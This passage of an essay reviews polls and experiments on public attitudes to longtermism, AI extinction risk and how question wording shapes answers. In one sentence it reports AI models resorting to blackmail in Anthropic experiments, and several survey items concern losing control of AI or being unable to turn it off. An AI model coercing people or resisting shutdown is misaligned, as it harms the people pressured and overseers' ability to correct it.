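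A small pilot study by Rethink Priorities supports some of these explanations. *Longtermism summary* describes two attitudes that go with resistance to longtermist policies. One is "presentism", the belief that people alive now matter more than people who might live later. The other is pessimism about whether anybody can usefully influence the distant future. Both predicted, for example, whether people preferred to spend public money on schools and hospitals or on reducing threats that may destroy humanity. Someone who cares about future people but thinks planning for them is hopeless needs a different argument from someone who doesn't care.

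In the same pilot, respondents tended to agree with an argument for putting people alive today first, while their answers to an argument for longtermism centred on the midpoint. The researchers suspected that many didn't know what to make of the longtermist argument. That argument was also extreme, concluding that how the future goes thousands or millions of years from now matters much more than anything else. Someone could reject it and still accept the milder view in Studies 2 and 3.

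A low rating for the name "longtermism" doesn't mean that people are indifferent to future generations. In *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations*, Law and Syropoulos (2025) found that such concern is widespread in the United States, and that Americans underestimate how much others share it. They ran two online surveys with 1,000 respondents in total, according to *New study*, their summary for general readers in Good Good Good. However, people who read "future generations" may think of their grandchildren rather than strangers in the year 4000.

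Distance in time may also matter more to people than distance in space. *The Long-Term Future: An Attitude Survey* polled 403 college-educated Americans before FTX collapsed, as research for MacAskill's book. Their agreement that people matter equally was stronger for people in faraway places than for people in the distant future. Survey respondents often agree with both a statement and its opposite, so comparing the answers about the two groups is more informative than the level of agreement for either.

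No one has properly tested any of these explanations. Researchers could show one group the existing description of longtermism, a second the same description with "our grandchildren's lifetimes" in place of "hundreds or thousands of years", and a third a version that mentions specific dangers. If people rated only the third version higher than the existing one, the problem would be abstraction, not the timescale.

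In both countries, younger people liked longtermism relatively more than older people did, though it still did poorly among younger people. In the American study, this trend depended partly on the youngest and oldest age brackets, which contained few people.

### What forecasters expected

Before publishing, Rethink Priorities asked users of Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, to predict some of the results. The users got four out of six wrong.

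| Comparison | Forecasters' favourite | Respondents' favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Effective giving or AI safety (Britain) | Effective giving (72%) | AI safety |
| Effective altruism or global catastrophic risk reduction (Britain) | Effective altruism (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| Effective giving or pandemic preparedness (Britain) | Effective giving (62%) | Pandemic preparedness |
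| Interest in learning about AI safety or pandemic preparedness (Britain) | Pandemic preparedness (67%) | AI safety |
| The name "existential security" or "global catastrophic risk reduction" (US) | Global catastrophic risk reduction (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| The name "longtermism" or "existential risk reduction" (US) | Existential risk reduction (70%) | Existential risk reduction |

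The forecasters were never very confident. If their probabilities had been accurate, they would have got about four of the six questions right on average, and two or fewer right about one time in ten by chance. They correctly guessed that "longtermism" and "existential security" would be the less popular names, but three of their four errors came from expecting people to prefer doing good in general to preventing disasters. The six questions aren't a random sample, because the researchers already knew the answers and chose only comparisons with statistically significant differences.

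### Cautions and later work

Rethink Priorities called these studies pilots and advised against relying on them heavily until it had repeated and extended them. The samples were only large enough to detect fairly big differences with confidence, and a different description might have changed the ranking. The studies tested names and short descriptions, not arguments, so an essay or speech in favour of longtermism could still persuade people who dislike the word.

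Respondents also rated several items side by side, which encourages comparison, so longtermism may look worse next to pandemic preparedness than it would alone on a website. To predict how many people would join a movement or sign up for a newsletter under different names, the researchers would need to show each person only one name and record what that person did. They planned to do this with realistic advertisements.

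The next published experiments tested wording about effective altruism rather than longtermism or terms for risk. In *Framing EA* (Prasad and Moss, 2025), 1,453 American adults rated taglines, sentences and nouns that the Centre for Effective Altruism was considering for its website. Taglines containing "doing good better", also the title of a book by MacAskill, consistently did worse than the others. A second study of 1,006 people compared two pairs of taglines that differed only in whether they said "doing good better" or "doing the most good", and "the most good" did clearly better in both. Calling effective altruism a "philosophy" or a "movement" instead of a "project" made only a small difference.

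No replication of the ratings for longtermism, existential risk and global catastrophic risk seems to have appeared since 2024. Study 3 partly replicated Study 2, since it used the same description of longtermism in a different country and again found it unpopular. Moss still describes longtermism as "distinctively unpopular as a framing", and says his team is comparing the effects of presenting effective altruism and presenting AI, including which kinds of people each approach recruits. According to its updates on Manifund, the team had also drafted a report by March 2025 on what respondents said about the names in their own words. Those comments could help show whether people object to the "-ism", the timescale of thousands of years or something else.

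## How question wording changes answers about AI and extinction

In April 2023, 4% of Americans picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. In another poll that year, 76% of American voters said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. These results are compatible, because someone can believe AI could threaten humanity and still think another cause of extinction is more likely. Many other apparent contradictions between polls on this subject also come from differences in the questions. Measuring the effect of the word "extinction" itself requires a different kind of study.

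### Answers from 4% to 76%

Several organisations polled people on AI and extinction in 2023, soon after ChatGPT made the subject news. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults in April. In early June, days after the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked another 2,407 for their views on the statement. YouGov interviewed 1,000 US citizens between 7 and 11 April. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported on a poll of 1,001 registered voters commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a new group that studies public opinion and advocates AI regulation.

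Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to name likely causes of extinction without showing them a list. They compared the answers with those from a British YouGov poll that used a list, and with answers to open questions that the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to inform the public about such risks, had asked Americans and Dutch people.

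| What people had to answer | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The single most likely cause of extinction, from a short list | Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | 4% chose AI |
| The three likeliest causes by 2100, with no list | Existential Risk Observatory, US and Netherlands | 7% and 11% named AI |
| The three likeliest causes in the next 100 years, with no list | Elsey and Moss, Britain, July–August 2024 | 9% named AI |
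| Up to three likely causes, from a list | YouGov, Britain, 2023 | 17% chose AI |
| How likely AI is to cause extinction within 10 and 50 years | Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | 9% and 22% said at least "moderately likely" |
| How likely AI is to end the human race, with no time limit | YouGov, US, April 2023 | 44% said "very" or "somewhat likely" |
| How concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | YouGov, US, April 2023 | 46% were very or somewhat concerned |
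| Whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Rethink Priorities, US, June 2023 | 59% agreed, 26% disagreed |
| Whether AI "could eventually" threaten the existence of the human race | AI Policy Institute, US, 2023 | 76% said it could |

Suppose a woman thinks that AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity this century, and that nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are each more likely to do it. She would say that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and she might well want the risk to be a global priority. But she wouldn't name AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, or call extinction moderately likely within ten years. Her answer could support a headline about public alarm or one about public indifference, depending on which question a pollster asked.

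The 76% figure is so high because the question's wording is easy to agree with. "Could" requires only that something is possible, "eventually" sets no deadline, and a threat to humanity's existence may never lead to extinction.

### Naming AI in the question

About 17% of Britons chose AI as a cause of human extinction when YouGov offered it on a list, but only 9% named it unprompted in another survey. The true effect of the list may be larger, because nearly everyone in the unprompted survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two on average. The extra answers should have raised every percentage in the unprompted survey. The percentages were higher there for climate change (58%, compared with 38% from the list) and pandemics (37%, compared with 29%), but lower for AI.

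Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of extinction by AI until a pollster mentions it, but then find it plausible. Or people may think of it but worry about looking silly, and feel reassured that it is an acceptable answer when they see it on a list.

Rethink Priorities collected some evidence on the second explanation in April 2023, when it asked Americans to guess what percentage of others thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said they held this belief themselves. Some respondents may have been hiding it, since people who hide an embarrassing belief may still attribute it to others. But people are also bad at guessing what others think, and most respondents guessed between 0% and 20%, so this is weak evidence of self-censorship.

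Naming a cause can also make people more concerned than they were about extinction in general. Before mentioning any cause, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were concerned about the end of the human race. It then asked about nine causes one by one, and 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity. AI came fifth, at 46%, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. The higher figure for nuclear weapons is odd, because anyone who fears extinction from one cause has reason to fear extinction in general. A specific story is easier to imagine, and so feels more likely, than the general outcome that includes it. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

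The same thing may happen with technology. In a later YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That is slightly lower than the share who usually say they are concerned about AI doing so, even though AI is a technology. The gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Percentages, deadlines and "concern"

When Rethink Priorities asked the public for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the average answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. A journalist could truthfully report any of the three as the typical view. A few high answers can produce gaps this large. For example, answers of 1%, 1%, 15%, 40% and 73% give the same three figures.

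Asked for the percentage chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100, only about 13% of people would say exactly zero. Yet an estimated 66% had called extinction by AI "not at all likely" in April, when Rethink Priorities asked about the next few decades and offered verbal answers instead of numbers. Some of that difference comes from the later deadline, which leaves more time for things to go wrong. But many people probably use "not at all likely" for anything below a few per cent, and others may type 15% or 20% to mean "maybe". Rethink Priorities warns that respondents may not understand what their numbers imply.

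For this reason, these results don't establish that the public is more pessimistic than the experts. According to Scientific American, half the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of a disaster at 5% or more. Their question covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A broader outcome should get a higher estimate, so the difference in wording can't explain why the researchers' median was lower than the public's.

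"Concern" is hard to interpret too. Rethink Priorities points out that people who say they are "very concerned" about AI ending the human race may mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they often worry about it. To separate these, it asked how much people worried in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI. About 72% worried only a little or not at all. In YouGov's poll from the same month, 46% were concerned about the end of humanity, so many of those people can't have been thinking about it often.

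In two YouGov polls, 46% of people said they were concerned about AI causing human extinction, even though YouGov changed how it asked. In the first poll, of 20,810 adults, it asked the question straight after quoting a warning from technology leaders about "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected that this primed people to be afraid. In the second, YouGov moved the warning to after the question and first gave people the chance to say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did.

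### Agreeing with a statement

People's tendency to say yes to survey questions inflates claims to know effective altruism. It probably also inflates the 59% who agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, though the size of the effect can't be determined from that survey. Rethink Priorities also asked whether people supported the statement and got almost the same result (58% in favour, 22% opposed), but both questions make it easy to say yes. A better check would give half the sample a reversed statement, that the risk should not be a global priority, and see how many people agree.

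In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo, most of the 1,770 Americans interviewed thought AI would destroy humanity one day, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, Android Central reported. If these figures are right, more than a tenth of the sample held both views. The views don't strictly contradict each other, since AI could destroy humanity without being more intelligent than us. Still, I suspect that many of the people who held both called each prediction "somewhat likely" as it came up, without comparing it with the others.

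The options a question offers can affect answers even more than people's tendency to agree. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. The same people answered both questions, which described the ban in almost identical terms. An advocate could use this poll to argue either that most voters want a ban or that few do.

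The institute also reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. It presents this as proof that wording makes little difference to the overall verdict, which is fair, since a majority favored oversight every time. But the range doesn't measure the effect of wording alone, because the questions also proposed different policies. The lowest figure was for testing models for national security risks, and the highest was for mandatory standards over no regulation.

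### What has changed since 2023

YouGov's question about concern best shows how opinion has changed, because the company has kept asking it in nearly the same words. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The share was 43% that November, when YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults, and 36% around the start of December 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov found that it rose again after March 2025. By the spring of 2026 it was 45%, in a poll of 1,099 citizens by YouGov (2026).

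Two polls of about 1,100 people can easily differ by four or five points by chance. The fall to 36% and the recovery were both larger than that, but the difference between 2023 and 2026 was not. The share of people who said they were concerned about extinction was about the same in 2026 as in 2023, even though AI systems had become much more capable.

People still pick AI less often than older dangers when they choose likely causes of extinction from a list. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let Americans choose up to three causes, and 16% chose robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 22% for an asteroid. The AI figure is close to the 17% found in Britain in 2023, but polls from two different countries can't show a trend. Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to choose AI (18% and 12%), perhaps because far fewer Republicans used one of their three choices on climate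 change. Elsey and Moss offer a similar explanation for their surprising finding that voters for Reform, a right-wing British party, were the most likely to name AI.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, in which 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% called this likely, but the polls used different samples and questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that people have become less pessimistic. The headline also changes the meaning of the result, because its 25% are the voters who called extinction likely and did not rank AI among their most important issues. Many more would probably have said yes if asked whether AI "could" end humanity.

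General unease about AI has not clearly grown either. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 62% of registered voters were more concerned than excited about AI. In 2026 it was 56% of likely voters, but 6% chose "not sure", an answer almost nobody seems to have given in 2023. Among people who gave an opinion in 2026, nearly 60% were more concerned, so most of the apparent drop may come from a change in the answer options.

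### Extinction compared with catastrophe and loss of control

Some polls have asked the same people about more than one kind of disaster. In a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, 86% of respondents believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, ten points more than believed it could threaten humanity's existence. A catastrophic event might be less severe than extinction, such as a power grid crash, so more people should expect one even if the choice of words has no effect.

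In YouGov's 2026 poll, 80% were concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", compared with 45% for the end of the human race. A decline in oversight is much milder than a loss of control, so this result doesn't show that people who write about AI risk should talk about control instead of extinction. For example, an insurance company reduces oversight when it lets software reject claims. People may be concerned about this because they have seen it happen, and would be just as concerned if the question used other words.

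In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 84% of likely voters agreed with a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems as they become more powerful, and that Congress should make sure somebody deals with it, while 7% disagreed. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

These are some of the highest figures in any poll on the subject, and the wording helps to explain them. The first item combines a claim about danger with a demand that Congress act, so people who doubt the danger but favor congressional oversight may agree anyway. The second is hard to oppose, because even someone who thinks superhuman AI is impossible can agree that nobody should build it without being able to control it. Neither item included a counterargument, whereas the institute's questions on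 individual proposals for safety tests and reviews presented both sides and got 59% to 71% support.

The institute could test the effect of wording by randomly varying the danger named in its item on control. One group would read that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI, a second would read the same about a worldwide catastrophe, and a third about human extinction. All three would then say whether Congress should address the risk, without having to agree that it is serious. With about 1,100 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in support from 80% to 75%.

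### Experiments that changed the wording at random

In April 2023, YouGov ran a small experiment that randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a proposed six-month pause in some AI development. Among people asked only about the pause, 57% supported it. Support was 61% among those also told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It was 60% among those who were also given the critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research.

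YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But each version went to only about 330 people, so the poll would probably have missed any difference smaller than 11 points. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a grave warning worded like this one wins over or repels a large part of the public.

The second version repeated the exact question from YouGov's earlier, much larger poll, in which 69% had supported a pause. Support fell eight points, more than chance would usually produce. YouGov ran the earlier poll just after the open letter, while the letter was in the news, and the preceding questions were different. The timing or the preceding questions therefore seem to have affected support more than whether YouGov quoted the warning.

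Rethink Priorities used the word "extinction" in the first of its experiments on effective altruist vocabulary (the second and third tested names such as "longtermism"). It showed about 1,400 American adults short descriptions of eight causes, without naming them. For each cause, it randomly assigned each person either a version the researchers considered moderate or one they considered controversial, so about 700 people saw each version. Respondents then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they would like a movement that promoted giving resources to the cause.

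The moderate wording for AI was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The controversial wording was about preventing possible threats from advanced AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity".

People generally liked the controversial versions less. The difference was large for factory farming, where the controversial version proposed to end the practice and campaign against eating animal products, and for the welfare of possible conscious AI systems. There was no difference for climate change and pandemics. Rethink Priorities places AI risk in neither group in its commentary, which suggests that the extinction version reduced support somewhat, but not by a great deal. With 700 people per version, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations, or roughly a quarter of a point on the scale.

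Any drop in AI's rating can't be attributed to the word "extinction" alone, because the two descriptions differ in several other ways. The moderate description includes a good outcome (safety) and a way to achieve it, while the other mentions threats twice and offers no method. Leaving out regulation could also lower the rating even if nobody minded the reference to extinction, since 75% of Americans told YouGov in 2026 that they wanted more regulation of AI.

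The controversial description of pandemic preparedness mentioned man-made diseases "which could threaten the destruction of humanity". People liked it as much as the moderate one, so mentioning the end of humanity does not put people off every cause. Rethink Priorities suggests that Covid-19 had made such warnings about disease seem less alarmist. If so, people may dislike warnings of extinction by AI because they find them implausible, and a different word for the same outcome would not help much.

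To find out, the researchers could write four descriptions of work on AI that include the phrase "through research and regulation", a clause saying that AI could cause extinction, both, or neither. Comparing the versions with and without the clause would show its effect separately from the effect of mentioning regulation. They could add a fifth version that replaced "extinction" with "the death of every human being". If people disliked both wordings, they would be objecting to the claim rather than to the word "extinction".

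### Why people rejected the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans in 2023 to explain their views of the statement. Two researchers sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into categories, and a comment could fall under more than one.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
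| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common objection was partly to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger people were much more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43% vs. 28%). Many of these respondents might still support laws on AI, since they denied only that its risks were comparable to those of pandemics and nuclear war. Only an experiment that tested the statement with and without the comparison could show whether the comparison gains more agreement than it loses.

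One person who rejected the idea of extinction still worried about AI. He thought governments using AI against their own people were a much greater danger than a rogue machine. A warning about catastrophe could suit someone like him better than one about extinction, because it would cover the danger he believes in.

Those who thought AI was not yet a threat often took this as reason enough to leave the problem for later. One complained that Siri couldn't reliably take down text messages. AI has improved so much since 2023 that fewer people might say this today. But if people put the problem off because they expect to have time to react, more capable AI won't necessarily change their minds. They would also need to hear why preparation has to start early.

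None of the eight reasons concerns effective altruism, FTX or the motives of the people who signed the statement. The researchers gave a separate heading to an objection that only two people raised, so they would probably have noticed even a few complaints about effective altruism. In the closest published comment, one person mocked the signatories, saying "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", but didn't connect them to any movement.

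People don't always know or admit why they disagree, and the question asked about the statement, not its supporters. The sample was also unweighted. So few Americans know effective altruism that the researchers could expect hardly any complaints about it. If about 0.33% of adults know the movement and dislike it, as the 2024 figures suggest, a group of 342, the number who disagreed, would include about one such person. The survey can't show whether that person would reject a warning because of who was behind it. But if even one in twenty of those who disagreed had been thinking of effective altruism and said so, the researchers would have seen about 17 such comments.

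## Experiments on reading about extinction

People who have just read that AI could wipe out humanity tend to rate the danger somewhat higher than people who haven't. The largest experiments on the subject found no consistent sign that such warnings make readers care less about the harms AI already does, as critics worry they do. In other research, most people don't see extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that some people survive, but the share who do roughly doubles when people are reminded of the future that humanity would lose.

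### The distraction claim

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." It described stories about existential risk as fearmongering and called for serious discussion of actual risks. Critics who take this view are usually referring to biased decisions, misinformation, fake pornography and lost jobs. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people can care about both kinds of risk.

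The complaint often includes a theory about money and power. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and this draws attention away from present harms. The paper questions both steps. It suggests that ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the fears. It also argues that even if talk of extinction attracted investors, this wouldn't necessarily make anyone neglect present harms. But it acknowledges that technology executives could distract from those harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

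A simpler version of the claim is that people can only worry so much about AI, so a reader who starts worrying about extinction will worry less about biased hiring software. Researchers can test this with an experiment.

### Three experiments with news headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi report three experiments on 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. All participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys, and nobody took part twice.

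Each experiment had four groups. One saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI. Another saw five about immediate risks, a third saw five about benefits, and the control group saw none. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, a measure the researchers call capability. The researchers later realised that this question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how serious it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (whether the outcome would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). They used all three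 measures in Study 3. For example, someone might think that AI could one day help create a deadly virus, doubt that this will happen within ten years, and still expect a terrible impact if it did.

In Study 3, people rated existential risks clearly lower than immediate risks on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. This is odd, since the end of humanity should have a greater impact than biased software. Some respondents may have used the impact question to show how seriously they took a subject, without really imagining that the outcome had happened.

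The table gives the effects of the existential headlines that the article reports.

| Belief | Study and scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below .005 | below .005 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | below .005 | .01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | .04 | .25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below .005 | below .005 |
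| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | .02 | .22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | .27 | .56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | .03 | .37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | .59 | .71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | below .005 | .051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | .45 | .67 |

The headlines made people slightly more confident that AI could cause an existential disaster. Their average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, the same as if 28 of every 100 readers had moved up one step and the rest had stayed where they were.

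Six of the seven results for immediate harm are positive, though they should be negative if worry about extinction crowded out worry about immediate harm. Only one of the six is still significant after adjustment. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, is the best evidence for the distraction claim.

### Why the p-values need adjusting

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning that they put them on record before collecting the data. This stops researchers from inventing a hypothesis to fit a surprising result, but it doesn't stop some results from being flukes. If the headlines had no effect on anything and the tests were independent, about 69 × 0.05, or 3.5, of them would still pass the usual 5% threshold. The chance of at least one false alarm would be

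1 − 0.95^69 ≈ 97%.

An adjusted p-value is higher than the ordinary one to allow for this. The p-value for the fall in Study 2 is well below the 5% threshold before adjustment and just above it afterwards. There is little difference between .051 and .049, so the stronger reason to doubt the fall is that it did not recur in Study 3.

Study 3 was also reasonably precise. Its published estimate and p-value imply a standard error of about 0.15 points for the impact of immediate harm, so plausible effects run from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.4 points, the size of the fall in Study 2.

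The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so the design may have mattered. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and everyone in that study rated only one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. The fall may also be a chance finding, since testing 69 hypotheses is bound to produce some. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Even if real, that effect would be too small to justify telling people to stop discussing extinction.

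The control group read nothing, which is a problem because five headlines about immensely powerful AI might persuade people that AI is more capable in general, including at spreading misinformation. That could explain why belief in AI's capability for immediate harm rose in Study 1, and it might have hidden a small distraction effect. In his survey of AI experts, Field used a better control group, which read a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither existential risk nor artificial general intelligence.

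The experiments don't separate extinction from loss of control either. Hoes and Gilardi describe the existential narrative as one in which AI systems escape human control, with possibly catastrophic results for humanity. Readers who became more worried may have been reacting to the loss of control, the catastrophe or both.

The researchers don't seem to have been trying to defend warnings about extinction. Hoes called the existential scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, according to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

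### Readers and institutions

Newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited staff, so either could neglect biased software while focusing on extinction, even if members of the public were no less concerned about bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, accepts that the headline experiments are evidence against distraction in individual readers, but treats the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as unsettled. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

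In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. This is a more cautious claim than the one in her article's title, that narratives about such risks "do not distract".

An experiment that takes a few minutes and shows people five headlines once also can't measure the effects of reading the news for years. Someone who reads about extinction every week, in a newspaper that has stopped covering biased software, may gradually forget about biased software. To detect this, researchers would have to follow readers for months, or track how newspapers and legislators divided their attention as warnings of extinction became more common.

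Ratings also let people avoid choosing between the two dangers, because they can give both a 9. A harder test would ask each group to divide $100 million between research on present harms and research on preventing extinction. Hoes and Gilardi did have participants rank the risks, and they measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development. But the main text of their article discusses only the capability, likelihood and impact ratings, so it doesn't show whether the headlines changed what people were willing to do or support.

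### Sentences, articles and talks

A brief warning about extinction had a small effect even before FTX collapsed. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues showed some participants a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". In that group, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of participants who saw no such sentence.

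Longer texts can have larger effects. In May 2024, researchers randomly assigned 877 Americans to read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, while 1,330 others read only a one-sentence definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.8 points. It raised support for federal regulation by only 0.2 points. The article concentrated on everyday problems, such as students who no longer learn to write, so the experiment shows how far one-sided coverage can move opinion but not how people react to reading about extinction. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than thirty seconds on the article but couldn't screen the control group this way, which may have exaggerated the effects a little.

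Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages. It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Readers' opinions of AI's effect on society became clearly worse. They also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, but were no more likely to expect AI to replace doctors, teachers and other workers.

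Hou and colleagues could not tell from the before-and-after comparison whether the packet had made people more worried about losing control. They had asked about different statements each time. One of the earlier statements was that people may rely too much on AI. One of the later ones was that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off, which is harder to agree with. Average agreement fell by 0.14 points among Doomsday readers, compared with about 0.35 among people randomly assigned to read neutral texts about language models and about 0.7 among those who read about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. The Doomsday packet may therefore have raised fear of losing control, though the researchers did not report a test of this comparison.

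Their study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions. Some of the other 718 participants read that nobody understands how AI models "think", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to most of their opinions. At least in a single sitting, a text's claims about AI affected opinions more than whether it described AI as a person or a tool.

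### Before-and-after tests

The most striking results come from studies that question people before and after showing them a warning. Alexia Georgiadis's *Paper summary* describes the Existential Risk Observatory's first such test, in which 500 Americans and Dutch people each read an article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The organisation tested seven more items on 350 Americans in April 2023. Its *AI x-risk in the news* reports that the average estimate rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

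None of these surveys had a control group. People who answer the same question before and after reading an article about extinction can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. The article is also fresh in their minds, so they may name AI as a possible cause of extinction without having become more worried. Georgiadis didn't measure how long the changes lasted, though she cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

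The Observatory also counted how many people became more "aware" of the danger. It asked them twice to list three possible causes of extinction and counted anyone who added AI or moved it higher the second time. 52% became more aware after reading an article in *The Economist*, compared with about 30% after an item from Fox News. But the Observatory treated people who moved AI down the list the same as those who didn't change their answer. If some people answered carelessly, those who happened to move AI up would count as more aware, and those who moved it down would not be subtracted.

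The organisation suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, since more than 80% of those who read *The Economist* article had some trust in the magazine, compared with around 58% for Fox News. This is plausible, but the items also differed in content and length. Only 50 people saw each one, so the difference between two outlets would have to be around 27 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Showing the same article under different outlets' names would be a much better test.

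Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction, or of some similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% didn't change their answer.

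Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates afterwards and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. These groups are tiny, and people who choose to spend an evening on the topic of extinction are unlikely to represent the public. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the experts had probably heard the arguments before.

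Noah Wilson also found large changes in a pilot study in which participants read a three-minute article on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Afterwards, 52% of participants were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

The early tests may overstate the effect the same articles would have now, because fewer people are new to the idea. In the Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any warning rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% the following April. By 2026 it was 34%, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The organisation says in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that its method is rough, since some respondents contradict themselves or don't take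 the questions seriously, but a rise this large is probably real. YouGov found about as much concern over extinction in 2026 as in 2023, but more people could be thinking of AI without prompting even if no more of them are worried.

### Is extinction worse than a catastrophe with survivors?

Someone who warns of extinction presumably thinks that the word conveys something worse than "catastrophe" does. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment that helps to test this, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of it to the public. It has three outcomes:

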